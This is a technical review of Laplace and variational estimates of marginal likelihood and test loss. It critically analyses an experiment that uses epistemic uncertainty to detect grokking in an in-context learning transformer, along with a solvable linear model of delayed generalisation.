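Online Laplace improved both networks, and the ResNet had the better score under either approximation, as it should. However, the scores do not estimate test loss. They are all higher than the test NLL, and the diagonal approximation gives a worse score than the Kronecker approximation even though its test NLL is lower. Comparing models by this score makes sense only if they use the same curvature approximation.

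Immer and colleagues also compared about 40 networks on each of three datasets, using the diagonal version. The rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on FashionMNIST. The networks on the CIFAR datasets ranged from 2 to 64 in width and from 1 to 110 in depth. A high correlation over this range shows that marginal likelihood separates poor architectures from good ones, but it is weaker evidence that marginal likelihood can choose between two similar networks. The study compared networks after training and did not track them during it.

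### Changes in the estimate during training

Like the exact posterior, the exact marginal likelihood stays constant during an ordinary run, but the Laplace estimate changes with the weights.

In the one-feature example from the section on last-layer Laplace, the estimated log marginal likelihood rises from −41.1 at a weight of 1 to −31.2 at the MAP value of 2.20. The whole 9.9-nat increase comes from the approximation. Including the gradient term that the standard formula drops would raise the estimate at a weight of 1 to −33.2.

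Immer and colleagues acknowledged that the weights are not at a minimum during training. They tried to correct for this, but the correction took more computation and did not give good results. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023) offer an explanation in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights. Keeping the gradient term gives the exact marginal likelihood of that linear model, and dropping it gives a lower bound. The bound equals the exact value if training reaches a point where the weights are a MAP estimate and the prior precision and noise level maximise the marginal likelihood.

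This justifies where online Laplace should end up, but not its estimates before then. Each training step changes the linear model, so its marginal likelihood can fall. Lin and colleagues tested both versions on five small regression datasets, using networks with 50 hidden units. Online tuning brought the network's weights close to the linear model's MAP estimate, while training with fixed settings did not. The corrected version changed the settings in larger steps, which made training less stable, and it did worse than every other method on two of the datasets.

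Both estimates peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its lowest point. Immer and colleagues had suggested using the marginal likelihood to decide, without validation data, when to stop training. In the runs that Lin and colleagues show, stopping at the peak would have ended training too soon. The final networks still generally predicted better than those trained with fixed settings, so an estimate that tracks test error poorly during training can lead to good final settings.

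### Whether marginal likelihood measures generalisation

Even an exact marginal likelihood can be misleading about generalisation. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that it measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data.

Suppose we estimate an average from 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1, and the prior on the average has a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 1,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 4.6 nats, which makes the data about 100 times less probable. Both priors give almost the same prediction for the next measurement, because the 100 measurements outweigh either prior. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats comes from predicting the first measurement, when the prediction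 depends on the prior alone.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out these early terms and scores only the predictions for later examples, given the earlier ones. In the example above, dropping just the first term removes almost all of the difference between the priors. They report that the conditional version aligns more closely with generalisation, while the ordinary marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation across trained network architectures.

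They also describe two ways in which tuning settings by marginal likelihood can go wrong:

- **Underfitting.** If the best weights are large, a prior wide enough to include them also covers many weights that fit badly. The marginal likelihood may then favour a narrower prior that excludes the best solution.
- **Overfitting.** With enough freedom in the prior, the prior itself can memorise the data. In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a regression model. Tuning that network by marginal likelihood led to overconfident predictions outside the range of the training data.

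The Laplace approximation adds another error because it covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is sin(w), so equally good values of w recur every 2π. Widening a uniform prior over w includes more of these values, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling because it includes only one of them. Neural networks also have many good solutions, so this error could make a wide prior look worse than it is.

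The evidence on the other side is mostly practical. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) used the marginal likelihood to learn which transformations of an image, such as rotations, should leave its label unchanged. Training loss is a poor guide to this choice because restricting a network can't improve its fit to the training data, but it can raise the marginal likelihood. The method raised test performance by up to 8–10 percentage points without validation data.

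That paper appeared in the same month as the criticism, so it is not a reply. The two are partly compatible, since Lotfi and colleagues list learning constraints such as rotation invariance among the strengths of the marginal likelihood. They also expect the bias towards underfitting to disappear with enough data. The main disagreement is about using the Laplace estimate to choose architectures and prior precisions for large networks. The high rank correlations reported in 2021 show that this can work, but not that it works for every set of candidates.

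Neither last-layer Laplace nor IVON is a natural choice for this purpose. Daxberger and colleagues found poor results with last-layer Laplace, and the 2022 invariance paper notes that model selection has failed with variational methods that, like IVON, ignore correlations between weights.

### Choosing between the two estimates

| | Leave-one-out estimate | Laplace marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
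| Labels | Training labels, plus held-out labels if they guide the choice of h₀ | Training labels |
| Result | An estimate of test loss | A score for comparing models or settings |
| Work per checkpoint | Errors and output derivatives on training examples; IVON already supplies the variances | A full pass over the data for the curvature, then its determinant |
| Known failures | Wrong if the variances have the wrong scale; too low for memorised examples | Depends on the prior and the curvature approximation; can peak before test error is lowest |

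Immer and colleagues' 2021 experiments recomputed a Kronecker-factored curvature every ten passes through the training data, which roughly doubled the training time. With IVON, the leave-one-out estimate avoids this step, but it still needs the derivatives of every output for each example. Computing these directly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 per ImageNet picture. One can instead sample networks from the Gaussian, and Nickl and colleagues used 150 samples for some of their sensitivity measurements. Because the leave-one-out loss is an average over training examples, one can also estimate it from a random subset of them. The determinant in the marginal likelihood does not split into a sum over examples.

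When labelled data are plentiful, holding some out is a simpler way to estimate test loss. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, 1,000 held-out examples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03, and each needs only a forward pass. The leave-one-out estimate is more useful when labels are scarce or the aim is to find unusual training examples. The marginal likelihood is more useful for tuning many settings at once because it provides a gradient for each.

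These experiments used image classifiers and small networks for regression or classification. Work on language models has focused on other uses of the Gaussian. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, for example, evaluates IVON on accuracy, calibration, text generation with several sampled models, and pruning. Good results on those tasks are not evidence that the variances can predict the effect of removing a training example.

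A language model that sees each text only once has less need for an estimate, because its loss on a new batch before the update is already a loss on unseen text. Leave-one-out estimates would be more useful in fine-tuning, where a model usually passes through a small dataset several times. Near-duplicates could still make the estimates too low, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training set.

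Both estimates of test loss can be far too low when a network memorises its training data. Suppose a network gives the right answer to a yes-or-no training example a probability of 0.999. Because the error is only 0.001, the logit would need a variance of about 6,900 for the estimated leave-one-out probability to fall to 0.5. The estimated test loss can therefore stay close to zero even if the network gets almost every new example wrong.

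The marginal likelihood has a different weakness. Once the network fits the training data almost perfectly, the fit term can hardly improve, so further changes come mainly from the size of the weights and the curvature. As the network becomes more confident on the training examples, the output curvature B falls, which can reduce the penalty even if predictions on new examples do not improve. In a run with delayed generalisation, neither estimate can replace a measurement on held-out data.

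## An experiment on delayed generalisation in a transformer

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is an abrupt rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 20 + 12 is 3 modulo 29. Training accuracy reached its maximum early, while accuracy on problems left out of training stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) points out that training loss and accuracy give no warning of this rise. A network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise, or it may never do so.

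The change inside the network can be more gradual than the change in test accuracy. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had grokked modular addition and found that it computed the answers using trigonometric identities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such work, this mechanism grew steadily while test accuracy was still flat. Researchers call a quantity that tracks such hidden development a progress measure.

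In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Qchohi and Rossi's experiment, published in April 2026, combines it with grokking, because their transformer has to learn during training how to infer new rules from a prompt. They propose using the collapse in epistemic uncertainty to detect generalisation without labels.

### The task and the four data splits

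Every problem follows a rule of the form z = ax + by mod 29. The prompt contains examples of (x, y, z), but never a or b. If the examples are (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 3), then a is 5 and b is 3, so the answer for x = 2 and y = 4 is 10 + 12 = 22. Two random examples determine the rule about 96% of the time, and three almost always do.

There are 841 possible rules and 841 possible input pairs (x, y). Dividing both sets into seen and unseen parts gives four data splits.

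| Split | Rules | Input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution training | Seen | Seen |
| In-distribution validation | Seen | Unseen |
| Out-of-distribution training | Unseen | Seen |
| Out-of-distribution validation | Unseen | Unseen |

The network trains only on the top split, although the third split's name makes it sound like training data too. The bottom split is the hardest test because neither its rule nor its inputs occurred in training.

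The task comes from *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), which explains why the number of training rules matters. A network that has seen few rules can memorise them and match each prompt to one, which fails on a new rule. With many rules, it can't memorise them all, so it has to work out the rule from the prompt. The paper's six-layer networks began to solve new rules at 256 training rules.

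Qchohi and Rossi used the same kind of network, with six layers, about 19 million weights and room for 32 examples. They trained it on 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 rules and on 30% to 80% of the input pairs. They used four random seeds for each combination, giving 120 networks for each of two optimisers. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or 200,000 with 512 rules.

### Uncertainty across finished networks

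With 256 or 512 training rules, both groups of networks solved new rules on familiar inputs with high accuracy, whatever the share of inputs used in training. Epistemic uncertainty also dropped sharply at these two rule counts. With fewer rules, it made up most of the total uncertainty on all three test splits. Both IVON and last-layer Laplace showed this pattern, so the drop does not depend on one way of fitting the Gaussian.

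This is a sweep across finished runs, so it can't show when uncertainty fell during training. It also can't show that generalisation was delayed, because a network that had generalised from the start would look the same at the end.

Part of the drop would occur even if the networks did not generalise. Qchohi and Rossi set IVON's effective sample size λ to the number of training rules times the number of training inputs. With 80% of the inputs, λ is about 21,500 for 32 rules and 345,000 for 512, so the starting standard deviation σ falls from 0.0068 to 0.0017. When sampled networks disagree only slightly, epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the variance of the weights, so this setting alone would reduce it by a factor of 16. Laplace behaves similarly because every training example adds curvature. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) confirms that under a linearised Laplace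 approximation, the posterior variance becomes inversely proportional to the amount of data.

But this effect is gradual. Between 128 and 256 rules, λ only doubles, so it can't explain a drop much larger than twofold there. Accuracy on new rules also changes at that point, so the rest of the drop probably comes from the networks' predictions.

The two methods are harder to compare with each other, because they describe differently trained networks.

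| | Laplace | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | IVON |
| Weight decay | 1 | 0.000001 or 0.00001 |
| Shrinkage of each weight per step, at the peak learning rate | 0.015% | 0.00005% or 0.0005% |
| Noise added to the weights in training | None | One sample per step |
| Weights with a distribution | 14,848 | About 19 million |

(The paper gives one value for IVON's weight decay in its table of settings and the other in its description of the runs. The shrinkage for IVON assumes that its curvature estimate h is still at its starting value of 1.)

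AdamW therefore shrank the weights 30 or 300 times as fast as IVON did. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, report that weight decay strongly influences whether and when networks grok. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show for a simple model that grokking can happen with no weight decay, and that too much keeps test accuracy below its target. Weight decay or weight noise could therefore explain why the AdamW networks generalised more widely on the hardest split, so that difference is not evidence that Laplace gives better uncertainty estimates.

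One weakness of the Laplace fit is its prior precision of 1, which was copied from AdamW's weight decay although the two are on different scales. The usual conversion multiplies the weight decay by the number of examples, which would give about 172,000 for 256 rules and 80% of the inputs. AdamW applies its decay separately from the gradient, so no single prior precision matches it exactly, but nothing in the training gives a reason to choose 1. The choice matters most for unfamiliar inputs, which are the subject of the experiment.

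The other weakness is that Laplace covers only the last layer, which holds less than 0.1% of the weights. That layer processes one position in the prompt at a time, so only the earlier layers can combine examples to find a and b. Laplace treats the weights in those layers as certain.

### Uncertainty during training

In the trajectory that Qchohi and Rossi plot, epistemic uncertainty peaks before accuracy crosses its threshold, but they do not say by how many steps. They write in one place that the collapse in uncertainty coincides with the transition, and in another that it comes before the transition.

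The captions do not name the method used to produce the curves. It was most likely IVON, which has a Gaussian at every step, whereas the paper describes Laplace fits only for final networks. Some doubt remains because Qchohi's master's thesis, *On the Role of Uncertainty in In-Context Grokking* (2026), describes using dropout, Laplace and IVON to measure uncertainty throughout training. The thesis is under embargo until March 2027. The two researchers also presented a poster on the work, *A Bayesian perspective on learning to grok in-context examples*, in July 2026.

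If the method was IVON, the collapse in uncertainty probably reflects changed predictions more than a sudden narrowing of the Gaussian. The paper does not report h or σ, so this is an inference from the settings. IVON's running average h changes so slowly (β₂ = 0.99999) that about 37% of its starting value remains after 100,000 steps. Halving σ within 5,000 steps would require h to quadruple. Starting from 1, that takes an average curvature of about 60 over those steps. If the curvature is below 1, σ grows instead.

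That supports the idea that the trajectory reveals something about the network, but does not show what changed. The sampled networks may have started to agree because they all learned to infer the rule. They may also have become more confident in general, which lowers epistemic uncertainty even if the logits vary as much as before.

A peak before the threshold is also not an early warning. In the linear model that Qchohi and Rossi use to explain their results, uncertainty peaks at 50% accuracy, and the threshold is 95%. If the transformer behaves the same way, a test set would show the network generalising before uncertainty peaked.

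### Changing the prompt of a trained network

Qchohi and Rossi ran two further tests on networks trained on 256 rules and 80% of the inputs. They kept the weights fixed and changed the prompt.

As the number of examples grew, aleatoric uncertainty fell and then levelled off, while epistemic uncertainty rose before it fell. The rise seems odd because more examples should leave less doubt about the rule, but it is partly due to what the entropy formula counts as epistemic.

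After one example, 29 rules are still possible, and they give 29 different answers for almost every new input. A network that solves the task perfectly gives each answer the same probability, so its prediction has an entropy of 3.37 nats. After three examples, the entropy is close to zero. If all the sampled networks solve the task perfectly, they make the same predictions after any number of examples, so all of this uncertainty is aleatoric rather than epistemic.

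*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) divides uncertainty differently. It calls uncertainty epistemic if it comes from having too few examples in the prompt, and aleatoric if it belongs to the task itself. By this definition, the 3.37 nats after one example would be epistemic, and further examples would remove them. The hump that Qchohi and Rossi found is therefore compatible with a network whose uncertainty about the rule falls steadily. The hump shows that predictions from different weight samples differ most when the prompt has a few examples.

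They argue that because both methods produce the hump, it is a property of the network. But both methods use the same entropy formula, which can produce a hump here for the same reason it can produce a peak during training.

The choice of 256 rules may matter too. In six-layer networks trained on 256 rules, He and colleagues found that the loss on new rules also changed direction as examples were added, with a surge after the first example. They attribute this to competition between memorised rules and a general method. For example, if the new rule is a = 5, b = 3, a network that has memorised a = 5, b = 10 may confidently apply the memorised rule after seeing only (1, 0, 5), which fits both. With 512 rules, they saw no such surge. Repeating the uncertainty test with 512 rules would show whether the hump depends on this competition.

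In the other test, Qchohi and Rossi added noise by replacing each z in the prompt with a random number, with a probability they varied between 0 and 1. They left the final question clean. As noise increased, accuracy fell smoothly and both kinds of uncertainty rose. They interpret the rise in aleatoric uncertainty as a correct response to more ambiguous labels.

At moderate noise levels, an ideal solver that knew about the noise could almost always find the true rule. If half the labels in a 32-example prompt are replaced, the true rule still fits about 17 examples, while a wrong rule fits about one on average. The network had trained only on clean prompts and had never needed to ignore a wrong example. Much of the added aleatoric uncertainty therefore probably reflects the network's limited method, so "irreducible label noise" is a poor name for it.

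Epistemic uncertainty rose more with Laplace than with IVON, which Qchohi and Rossi take as a sign that IVON's distribution is more robust to corrupted prompts. A narrower Gaussian would have the same effect, because networks sampled close to the mean give similar predictions. The networks under the two Gaussians also differ. Higher uncertainty on a corrupted prompt may be desirable if the network's answer is more likely to be wrong.

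### The label-free claim

Computing epistemic uncertainty does not require the answer to the question at the end of the prompt, and in this experiment neither does measuring accuracy on a new rule. The prompt contains up to 32 worked examples, and the network predicts the z of each one from the examples before it. Comparing those predictions with the z values in the prompt gives the network's accuracy on the rule without additional labels.

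The method would be more useful where inputs come without answers, as in ordinary image classification. There it would have to distinguish networks that have generalised from networks that are wrong, and low epistemic uncertainty isn't enough to do this. This uncertainty is zero if all the sampled networks are certain of the same answer, right or wrong, or if they all give every answer the same probability.

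The sweep is somewhat reassuring because networks trained on few rules had high epistemic uncertainty, so they were generally not confident and wrong in the same way across samples. However, the IVON networks trained on 256 or 512 rules reached competitive accuracy on the hardest split only with the largest shares of inputs. Qchohi and Rossi describe a drop in uncertainty at these task counts without limiting it to those shares. If uncertainty also dropped in networks trained on fewer inputs, some of those networks had low epistemic uncertainty and poor accuracy. Plotting epistemic uncertainty against accuracy for all 240 networks would show whether this happened.

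A longer run would provide another test of the uncertainty estimates. He and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps and found that with 256 rules, the accuracy of six-layer networks on new rules first improved and then deteriorated. Qchohi and Rossi stopped their 256-rule runs at 100,000 steps, possibly before any such decline. If the estimates are a reliable diagnostic, uncertainty should rise again as the network falls back on memorised rules. If it stayed low, it would wrongly suggest that the network still generalised.

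Qchohi and Rossi also recorded calibration error and log-likelihood, which could expose confident mistakes. A network that gives all 29 answers the same probability has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 3.37, so a network with a higher NLL puts too little probability on the right answers. They mainly discuss accuracy and the two kinds of uncertainty.

They also omit a comparison with the entropy of a single ordinary network, which needs no labels and no distribution over weights. Their results hint that epistemic uncertainty might do better, because aleatoric uncertainty, which should be close to the entropy of one network, stayed high where epistemic uncertainty dropped. But epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total at low task counts, so the total, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, may have dropped too. In that case, splitting it into epistemic and aleatoric parts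 would add little to the diagnosis.

Finally, someone has to choose a cut-off below which epistemic uncertainty counts as low. The measured uncertainty depends on λ, on the prior precision and on the number of samples. With 16 samples, for example, it can't exceed 2.77 nats, while with 64 the limit is the 3.37 nats set by the 29 possible answers. A cut-off chosen on labelled runs might therefore not transfer to a run with other settings.

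### Other progress measures

Qchohi and Rossi do not compare epistemic uncertainty with the many other progress measures that now exist. To develop the traditional kind, researchers find the mechanism that the finished network uses, define a measure of it, and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. This can explain a past transition but is little help in monitoring a network whose eventual solution nobody knows. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no such analysis but are harder to interpret.

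Spectral entropy is probably the closest competitor to epistemic uncertainty, since it needs neither labels nor a distribution over weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, run a set of inputs through the network and record the d features that enter its final layer. They calculate

spectral entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d

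where pₖ is the share of the features' variance along the k-th principal direction. The result is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. For the 512 features in the transformer above, a value of 0.61 would correspond to variance spread evenly over about 45 directions.

In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, spectral entropy fell below 0.609, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. When Truong and colleagues changed training to prevent this fall, grokking was delayed by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the overall size of the weights changing as it normally would, the delay was about 8,300 steps. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone. But spectral entropy also collapsed in fully connected networks that never grokked, so a fall does not always mean that grokking will follow. Qchohi and Rossi report no comparable intervention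 or check on a different architecture.

Lin and Wang show that a measure that works on one task can fail on another. They trained networks to judge whether two numbers have the same parity, meaning both are even or both are odd. One standard measure, the test loss computed from only the part of the output that follows the correct rule, stayed flat for thousands of epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early and did not predict the later fall in test loss.

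They obtained a much earlier signal by changing the weight decay for 500 epochs at many points along the plateau, then restoring it and letting training continue. Early on, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the network generalised. Later, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring, since a single example run required 3,310 additional branches of training. It also requires test labels to determine when each branch generalises.

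Some measures change only after the network has generalised. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions that the network uses to represent its input numbers. It went on falling for at least 10,000 steps after the jump in accuracy. Two settings had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at the jump but about 42 and 12 after long training, so a comparison at the jump would have missed the difference. (The setting that stayed at 42 never fully generalised.)

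Truong found that 87% of the compression was complete at the jump without LayerNorm, a layer that rescales the features, but 25% was complete with it. The transformer in the uncertainty experiment uses LayerNorm, so its features, which the last-layer Gaussian depends on, may have kept changing long after it generalised. In the sweep across finished networks, those with 512 rules trained for twice as long as the others, so their lower uncertainty could partly reflect more time after the jump.

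| Measure | Timing | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty (Qchohi and Rossi) | Peaks before the accuracy threshold | Lead not stated; can be low for wrong answers |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Falls 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy, on average | Also falls in networks that never grok |
| Loss curvature (Xu) | Rises 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation | Raising it does not speed up grokking |
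| Response to weight decay (Lin and Wang) | Becomes orderly 4,000 epochs before 90% accuracy | Needs thousands of training branches and test labels |
| Effective rank (Truong) | Settles at least 10,000 steps after grokking | Misleading when measured at the jump |

The leads can't be ranked, because the tasks, the units and the definitions of generalisation differ. A lead measured to 99% accuracy can include much of the visible rise, while the 50-epoch lead in the parity experiment ends at the first fall in test loss. *ILDR* (2026) proposes measuring how well the network's features separate the classes, and reports that the size of the weights, a popular measure in earlier work, typically changes at or after the transition. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, uses a measure based on gradients. The main test uses the same four examples for training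 and evaluation, so it can't show a link to performance on unseen data.

### Failed runs and natural language

Comparing these measures fairly would require computing them all on the same runs, including runs that never generalise. Of 1,000 parity networks that Lin and Wang trained, only 177 reached 95% test accuracy, and they selected 30 with a clear, late jump for their main analysis. That selection suits a study of how grokking happens, but a test of a diagnostic would also need the 823 networks that fell short of 95%, to count how often epistemic uncertainty collapses in a network that never learns the rule.

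Networks that lose the ability to generalise would be equally informative. Prakash and Martin, whom Truong cites, continued training far past the jump in test accuracy, which eventually fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

All the uncertainty results above come from one synthetic task, and Qchohi and Rossi leave larger models and language tasks to future work. Xu tested a different measure, loss geometry, on tasks closer to language, but these still used artificial languages. One was SCAN, where a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions, and the other used strings of brackets.

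Research on natural language has mostly examined uncertainty in trained models. Qchohi and Rossi cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which adding examples to a language model's prompt first worsened its calibration and then improved it. This resembles the hump in epistemic uncertainty, although calibration error and epistemic uncertainty are different quantities. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) try to separate failures caused by the data from failures caused by the model when a language model learns from its prompt, in order to measure confidence in its predictions more reliably. Tracking grokking in such a model would require the same measurements at many checkpoints, on tasks it learns to solve late in training.

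## A linear model that can be solved exactly

Qchohi and Rossi support their transformer experiment with a linear regression model whose entire training path can be calculated from a formula. In this model, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy, and a form of uncertainty peaks during training. They conclude that accuracy and epistemic uncertainty reflect the same mechanism. Their model extends one from *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023). The earlier model has a single weight vector with no distribution around it.

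### The path of the Gaussian

The model has n training examples and d weights, and r = d/n is the ratio between them. Every input coordinate is an independent standard normal number. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ², and the prior gives each weight a variance of τ². With X for the table of training inputs and y for the labels, define

A = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ² and b = Xᵀy/σ²

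The posterior is then exactly Gaussian, with mean A⁻¹b and covariance A⁻¹. Nobody needs training to find it, but to imitate variational training, the model lets a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ approach it gradually. The equations come from Lambert, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Variational inference via Wasserstein gradient flows*. The Gaussian keeps moving in the direction that most quickly reduces its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior, where the distance between two Gaussians depends on how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. For linear regression this gives

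dμ/dt = b − Aμ

dΣ/dt = 2I − AΣ − ΣA

Both equations have exponential solutions. With a subscript 0 for the starting values and ∞ for the final ones,

μ = μ∞ + e^(−At) (μ₀ − μ∞)

Σ = Σ∞ + e^(−At) (Σ₀ − Σ∞) e^(−At)

The matrices are easier to read one direction at a time. Let ν be an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, the covariance of the training inputs. Along its direction, the mean's distance from its final value shrinks as e^(−at), with

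a = (n/σ²)ν + 1/τ²

The squared distance and the gap in the variance both shrink as e^(−2at). In one time unit, the mean's distance shrinks by 86% along a direction with a = 2 and by 2% along a direction with a = 0.02.

The labels appear only in b, which affects the mean but not the covariance. Replacing every label with a random number would therefore not change how the Gaussian's width evolves.

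### Why test loss lags behind training loss

Define the excess loss as the current loss minus its final value. If the starting error is spread evenly over all directions, then

excess test loss ≈ C × average of e^(−2at)

excess training loss ≈ C × average of ν e^(−2at)

where C is the excess loss at the start and the averages run over the eigenvalues. The factor ν is the only difference. A test input is equally likely to point in any direction, so errors in all directions count equally. The training inputs vary little along a direction with a small ν, so an error there hardly affects the training loss. Training also corrects such an error slowly, because the training loss supplies the gradient.

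The true covariance of the inputs is the same in every direction, but the covariance of a finite sample varies by direction. When n and d are both large, the sample covariance's eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which runs from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)² for r below 1. The eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25 with four examples per weight (r = 0.25), and between 0.01 and 3.61 with about 1.2 examples per weight (r = 0.81).

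Late in training, only the slowest directions still contribute, and their eigenvalues are close to the minimum, (1 − √r)². Both losses then decay in proportion to t^(−3/2) e^(−κt), with

κ = 2[(n/σ²)(1 − √r)² + 1/τ²]

The training loss carries the extra factor ν, which is now about (1 − √r)². The test loss is therefore higher by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². To reach the level that the training loss has already reached, it has to fall by that factor at rate κ, which takes

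delay = ln[1/(1 − √r)²] / κ = ln[1/(1 − √r)] / [(n/σ²)(1 − √r)² + 1/τ²]

Choose the time unit so that n/σ² = 1, and let 1/τ² = 0.01.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Late test loss divided by training loss | 4 | 100 |
| Slowest rate, a | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Delay | 2.7 | 115 |

The delay grows 43-fold, mostly because the slowest direction becomes 13 times slower. The prior matters only when the data are scarce. Without the prior, the delays would be 2.8 and 230.

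Levi and colleagues derived the corresponding formula without a prior and found that the test loss falls at a rate proportional to the current training loss. Once the training loss is small, the gradient is also small, so the test loss improves slowly. Their simulations with 1,000 inputs matched the predicted curves without any fitted parameters.

They call grokking in this model an artefact of how one defines accuracy. A regression has no right or wrong answers until someone sets a tolerance, and accuracy rises when the loss falls below the level that the tolerance implies, though nothing special happens to the loss at that point. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) takes this to an extreme with a family of classifiers whose features never change. In this family, the delay before generalisation grows without limit, while the time accuracy takes to rise from zero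 to one shrinks towards zero. The expected test loss hardly changes during that rise.

### Where the uncertainty peak comes from

Qchohi and Rossi count a prediction as correct if its squared error is at most ε. They treat the errors late in training as draws from one Gaussian centred on zero, whose variance is twice the excess loss L. The accuracy is then

accuracy ≈ erf(√(ε/(4L)))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. They define the uncertainty as the entropy of success, meaning the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with this probability.

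| Excess loss | Accuracy | Entropy of success (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100ε | 6% | 0.22 |
| 10ε | 18% | 0.47 |
| 1.10ε | 50% | 0.69 |
| ε/8 | 95% | 0.19 |

The entropy is low when almost every prediction fails, peaks when half succeed, and falls as more succeed. It peaks at an excess loss of about 1.10ε. The excess loss then has to fall by a factor of almost nine, to ε/8, before accuracy reaches 95%.

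Training and test predictions each have their own peak. The time between the two peaks follows the same formula as the delay in accuracy, and Qchohi and Rossi therefore argue that one can define grokking time through uncertainty as well. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very small tolerance, however. Suppose r = 0.81 and the tolerance puts the 95% point at a thousandth of the starting excess loss. Evaluating the averages over the eigenvalues numerically, instead of using their late-time form, gives these times:

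| Event | Training | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy peak | 5 | 29 | 24 |
| 95% accuracy | 16 | 63 | 47 |

The formula predicts a delay of 115 for both events, but the two real delays are much shorter, and one is twice the other. If the 95% point is at a millionth of the starting excess loss, the delay in accuracy is 87, still well short of the limit. Levi and colleagues give a correction for finite tolerance, which also shortens the delay. The formula is therefore better at showing how strongly the delay depends on r than at predicting its length.

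### How much of the link is built in

Computing the entropy of success requires the true labels, whereas the transformer's epistemic uncertainty is computed from the network's predicted probabilities alone. The linear model's peak therefore can't support the claim that uncertainty detects grokking without labels.

The entropy of success is also a function of accuracy, so it adds no information to the accuracy curve. It loses some, because it has the same value at 5% accuracy as at 95%. Any event that happens when the excess loss crosses a fixed level would have the same late-time delay, even if it is unrelated to uncertainty. The formulas for the two delays match because of this choice of definition.

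Another problem with calling this entropy epistemic is that the peak comes from a formula that uses the accuracy over all examples. For a single example, the entropy of success measures disagreement between sampled weights, because some samples give an answer within the tolerance and others do not. But suppose the sampled weights always agree, and are right on half of the examples and wrong on the rest. Every example then has an entropy of zero, but the formula gives its maximum, 0.69 nats.

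The same thing can happen within the model. If the covariance starts at its final value, it never changes, and all the excess loss comes from the error of the mean. The formula still predicts a full peak, but the peak reflects how wrong the average prediction is, since the uncertainty about the weights is constant.

### Ordinary epistemic uncertainty in the same model

The model also has an ordinary epistemic uncertainty, defined as in the transformer experiment. Averaged over test inputs, it is approximately

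½ ln(1 + Tr(Σ)/σ²)

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances in all directions, and σ² is also the true noise variance. A lemma in Qchohi and Rossi's appendix describes its path for three kinds of starting covariance:

- If the Gaussian starts narrower than the posterior in every direction, epistemic uncertainty only rises.
- If it starts wider in every direction, epistemic uncertainty only falls.
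- If it starts with the posterior's covariance, epistemic uncertainty stays constant.

None of these paths has a peak. For r = 0.81 and the earlier settings, epistemic uncertainty falls from 2.20 to 0.75 nats if the Gaussian starts at the prior, and rises from 0 to 0.75 nats if it starts with zero width. The mean follows the same path in both runs because its equation does not contain Σ. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore fall in one run and rise in another even when their average predictions improve identically.

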